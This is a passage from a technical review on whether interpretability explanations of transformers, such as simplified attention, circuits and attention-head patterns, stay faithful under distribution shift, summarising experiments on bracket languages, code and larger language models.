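The method chooses $V$ to minimize the average size of the dropped parts of the vectors over the training sample. This is a surrogate fit on $P$, but the loss measures only the size of these parts, not their effect on the prediction. A vector's component along a direction can be small in the sample and still determine which bracket gets the most attention.

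In the bracket networks, one of the leading directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even. Parity is useful because an even number of symbols always separates an opening bracket from its partner, but it doesn't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6. When the simplified networks attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of places from the right one. Short strings have few such positions, so the loss of detail seldom matters. At depths of 11 and 12, a simplified network with eight dimensions often failed where the full network succeeded. The full network may separate these depths along directions that shallower strings hardly use.

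One-hot attention errs the other way because it removes a weakness of the network. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct opening bracket, which is round, and 0.3 to each of two square ones. The square brackets together outweigh the round one in the average, so the network closes with the wrong type. One-hot attention uses only the round bracket and gets the answer right. The simplified network is then more accurate than the original where it is unfaithful, and Bewley warned that this could hide a black box's limits.

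### Simplified attention in models of computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, with brackets nested at most three deep. Each layer had four attention heads working in parallel. The researchers simplified the networks by reducing the dimensions of one head at a time, then compared the simplified and full networks on new Java functions, more deeply nested Java, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

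Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords, which the network can probably predict from nearby text. In the worst case, simplifying one head left 75% agreement on repeated names in Java and as little as 61% in a new language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying a name requires attending to exactly the right place, and the dropped dimensions seem to matter more for this in unfamiliar languages.

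These percentages cover only characters the full network predicted correctly, so they are also the simplified network's accuracy on those characters. On characters the full network got wrong, the two networks agreed less often overall, but the gap between languages was generally smaller. The difference between Java and the other languages was statistically significant, although the test compared only three trained networks.

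More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. They also trained networks to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplifying these networks caused no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training. Fidelity therefore does not always drop, even when the inputs are new in a way that people would notice.

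### Whether wider data would close the gap

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification on a wider range of inputs would help in some cases, for example if the clustering data included deeper strings. This may not always be enough, because a feature can matter for the output and still account for little of the variation between vectors. Suppose one feature has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 0.1, even in the wider data. A method that keeps only the direction of greatest variance will still keep the first and drop the second.

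Results for larger models suggest that wider data can help a great deal, at a price. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They used two tasks: adding numbers, and recalling which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. They scored a circuit $C$ against the full model $G$ by

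$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct answer over an alternative and $\varnothing$ is a model with no working circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed prompts closed the gap without a larger circuit. However, 15% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared otherwise only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A reader who took it for a single mechanism would be wrong, and its high scores would give no warning. (The score is also an average, so errors can cancel. If the full model has a lead of 2 on each of two prompts, a circuit with leads of 4 and 0 gets a perfect score when $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.)

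The result is also a refit, which helps only with shifts that someone thought to include.

### Networks that agree on familiar data and follow different rules elsewhere

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025; figures from the 2026 revision) asked whether a network's internals on familiar data reveal what it will do on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. The labels could be learned through either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket come before its partner. Both rules fit the training data perfectly because it contained no string, such as ")(", that satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

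All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, so either rule would have been an almost perfectly faithful explanation of any of them. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. A network that agrees with one rule on a share $a$ of these strings agrees with the other on $1-a$. Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the counting rule on every string, and 28 agreed with the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule alone for familiar data, because it accepts half of the invalid strings there.

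To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at the attention weights at the end of each string. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In ")(()", only the first position is a violation. An attention head tracks violations if some threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions. They looked for heads that tracked violations on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

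Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head agreed with the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. Of the networks that agreed this often, 68% had such a head. Agreement on more than half of the strings is a looser standard than high fidelity. Only three of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule completely.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions for networks they had held out. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above a randomly chosen network outside it, so guessing would score 0.5:

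| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Examining the networks' internals was the only approach that worked when the training settings were new, but it was unnecessary when similar networks were available for comparison.

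A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The competing rules were to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so models with such a head were only moderately more likely than average to follow the rule.

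### Patterns that predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly, to test whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour. In the bracket networks, the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently favoured violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the change. Others, called sign-matching heads, favoured violations only if the string's last position was a violation. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the change, so their attention had been suppressing the rule it was associated with. In the question-forming models, a similar intervention had almost no effect.

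For this result, however, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, intervening on either type tended to reduce agreement with the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones, so the heads that suppressed the rule were not quite the same set as the heads that predicted it from familiar data. Li and colleagues describe the separation between prediction and cause as a "proof of existence", not a general result.

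Causal tests on familiar data were also a poor guide to behaviour on new data. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on new strings, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Backup parts of a network may compensate for the loss of a head on familiar strings but not on others.

### Defining robustness by prediction or by mechanism

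The definitions of transfer robustness in terms of $L_Q(E)$ set a predictive standard. $E$ passes if its outputs match those of $B$ on the shifted data, however each model produces them. A mechanistic standard also requires the parts of $E$ to correspond to parts of $B$. Suppose $E$ has an internal variable $v$ that supposedly corresponds to the activity $r$ in some part of $B$. One way to extend the loss is to replace both with their values for another input $x'$ and compare the results:

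$$L_Q^{\text{mech}}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x' \sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(E_{v \leftarrow v(x')}(x),\; B_{r \leftarrow r(x')}(x)\big)\Big]$$

If $x'$ always equals $x$, this is the ordinary loss.

The mechanistic standard can expose a wrong explanation without any shifted data. In the example with two features that are always equal on $P$, $E$ tests $x_1$ and $B$ tests $x_2$. If the network stores each feature separately, replacing only its stored value of $x_1$ with one of the opposite sign changes the output of $E$ but not that of $B$. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that accurate predictions do not by themselves establish a mechanism that can be manipulated.

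Li and colleagues defend the predictive standard. They compare their method with genetics, where researchers can use a correlation between red hair and sensitivity to pain without knowing the mechanism. But finding such a correlation requires a population, so an auditor with one bail model can't tell which of its internal patterns correlate with which rules unless someone has trained many comparable models and tested them on the shifted data.

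The choice of standard should depend on what the explanation is for. A hospital that wants to know which patients $B$ will label high risk needs accurate predictions. A developer who wants to remove a network's reliance on asthma needs to know which parts to change, and changing a head that is only correlated with the behaviour would not help. In both cases the explanation has to hold on $Q$, because a mechanism that researchers confirmed on $P$ may work differently after a shift.

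### Causal features that predict errors on shifted data

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a model's internal mechanisms help predict its behavior on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer altered prompts correctly, using features that cause its answers on familiar prompts.

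In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were working and that Ben gave a book to someone, and must name the recipient, Anna. Earlier research had found that models solve this by computing whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located this variable in the model's internal activity. In a method they call counterfactual simulation, they copied the variable's value from each new prompt into the model's runs on prompts it had answered correctly. If the value is "first", a run on a prompt about Carla and Dan should now produce "Carla". The more reliably the copied value produced the expected name, the more confident the researchers were that the model had answered the new prompt correctly.

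They compared it with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the activity at the prompt's last token. Half of the test answers were correct, and the scores work as they did for Li and colleagues' predictors:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, with another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
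| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Countries of cities, with other examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Refusing questions about Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten shifts tested. Its performance also declined less as the shift grew. In the task about cities, the model's accuracy was 89% when the example cities were in Vietnam and 72% when they were in Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 between these cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

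Predicting whether $B$ is correct differs from predicting its output. In the tasks about names and prices, though, the explanation is an algorithm that always computes the right answer, so its fidelity on valid answers equals the model's accuracy. In the task about names, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with a rephrased question. Counterfactual simulation estimates for each prompt whether the explanation still holds. It needs the new prompts and access to the model's internals, but not true labels.

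The method depends on knowing much of the mechanism in advance. On familiar multiple-choice questions, where the known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option, the method predicted errors no better than the model's confidence did. Some activity in early layers had a large causal effect on the model's answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes it properly whether or not it answers correctly.

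Huang and colleagues chose changes that leave the task's solution the same, such as typing errors or another language, and kept those that noticeably reduced accuracy. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend a related test for explanations in general, which is whether a claimed mechanism predicts behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts. Strings such as ")(" provide such a shift for the nesting rule, because the counting rule gives the opposite answer on them. The test helps to choose between explanations that fit $P$ equally well. These shifts would be too narrow as a complete shift set, because they leave out conditions in which the mechanism itself breaks down, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training.

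### How far the results extend to larger language models

The 2026 studies of larger models find failures similar to those in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, but they don't replicate it directly because they test circuits instead of reduced dimensions or clusters. Besides mixing tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, with different wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on related versions. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored clearly lower than the circuit found on the new version, which makes this a test of regret.

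Of 136 pairs of task versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The totals depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because 101 of the pairs came from the task about objects in boxes. All nine pairs that involved continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions.

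Circuits that look different can also be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the task fixed and varying how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure but worked across all word frequencies, and in every model above the smallest size, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Refit stability was therefore poor, but transfer robustness was good. The tests were capable of finding a difference, since they did so in small networks that had learned two separate rules.

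Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's score depends on which connections researchers leave active during testing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery method rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score in such a study therefore describes a larger set of connections than the method selected.

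Guarantees for models of this size don't yet cover distribution shift. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of features. The paper bounds the original model's average loss using the loss of the rebuilt version, the change in loss that rebuilding causes, and how often new text needs features absent from the calibration data. The bound was informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it assumes all the text comes from one distribution. A shift could increase any of the three terms.

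The question is still open for models that solve hard problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict such failures in olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and must predict from the model's internals whether it will still succeed. The proposal's written description requires a robust model to succeed on every variant, but its formula marks a model as fragile only if it fails on most of them, so a model that fails on 40% would count as robust. In early tests on a model with eight billion parameters, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's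 uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.
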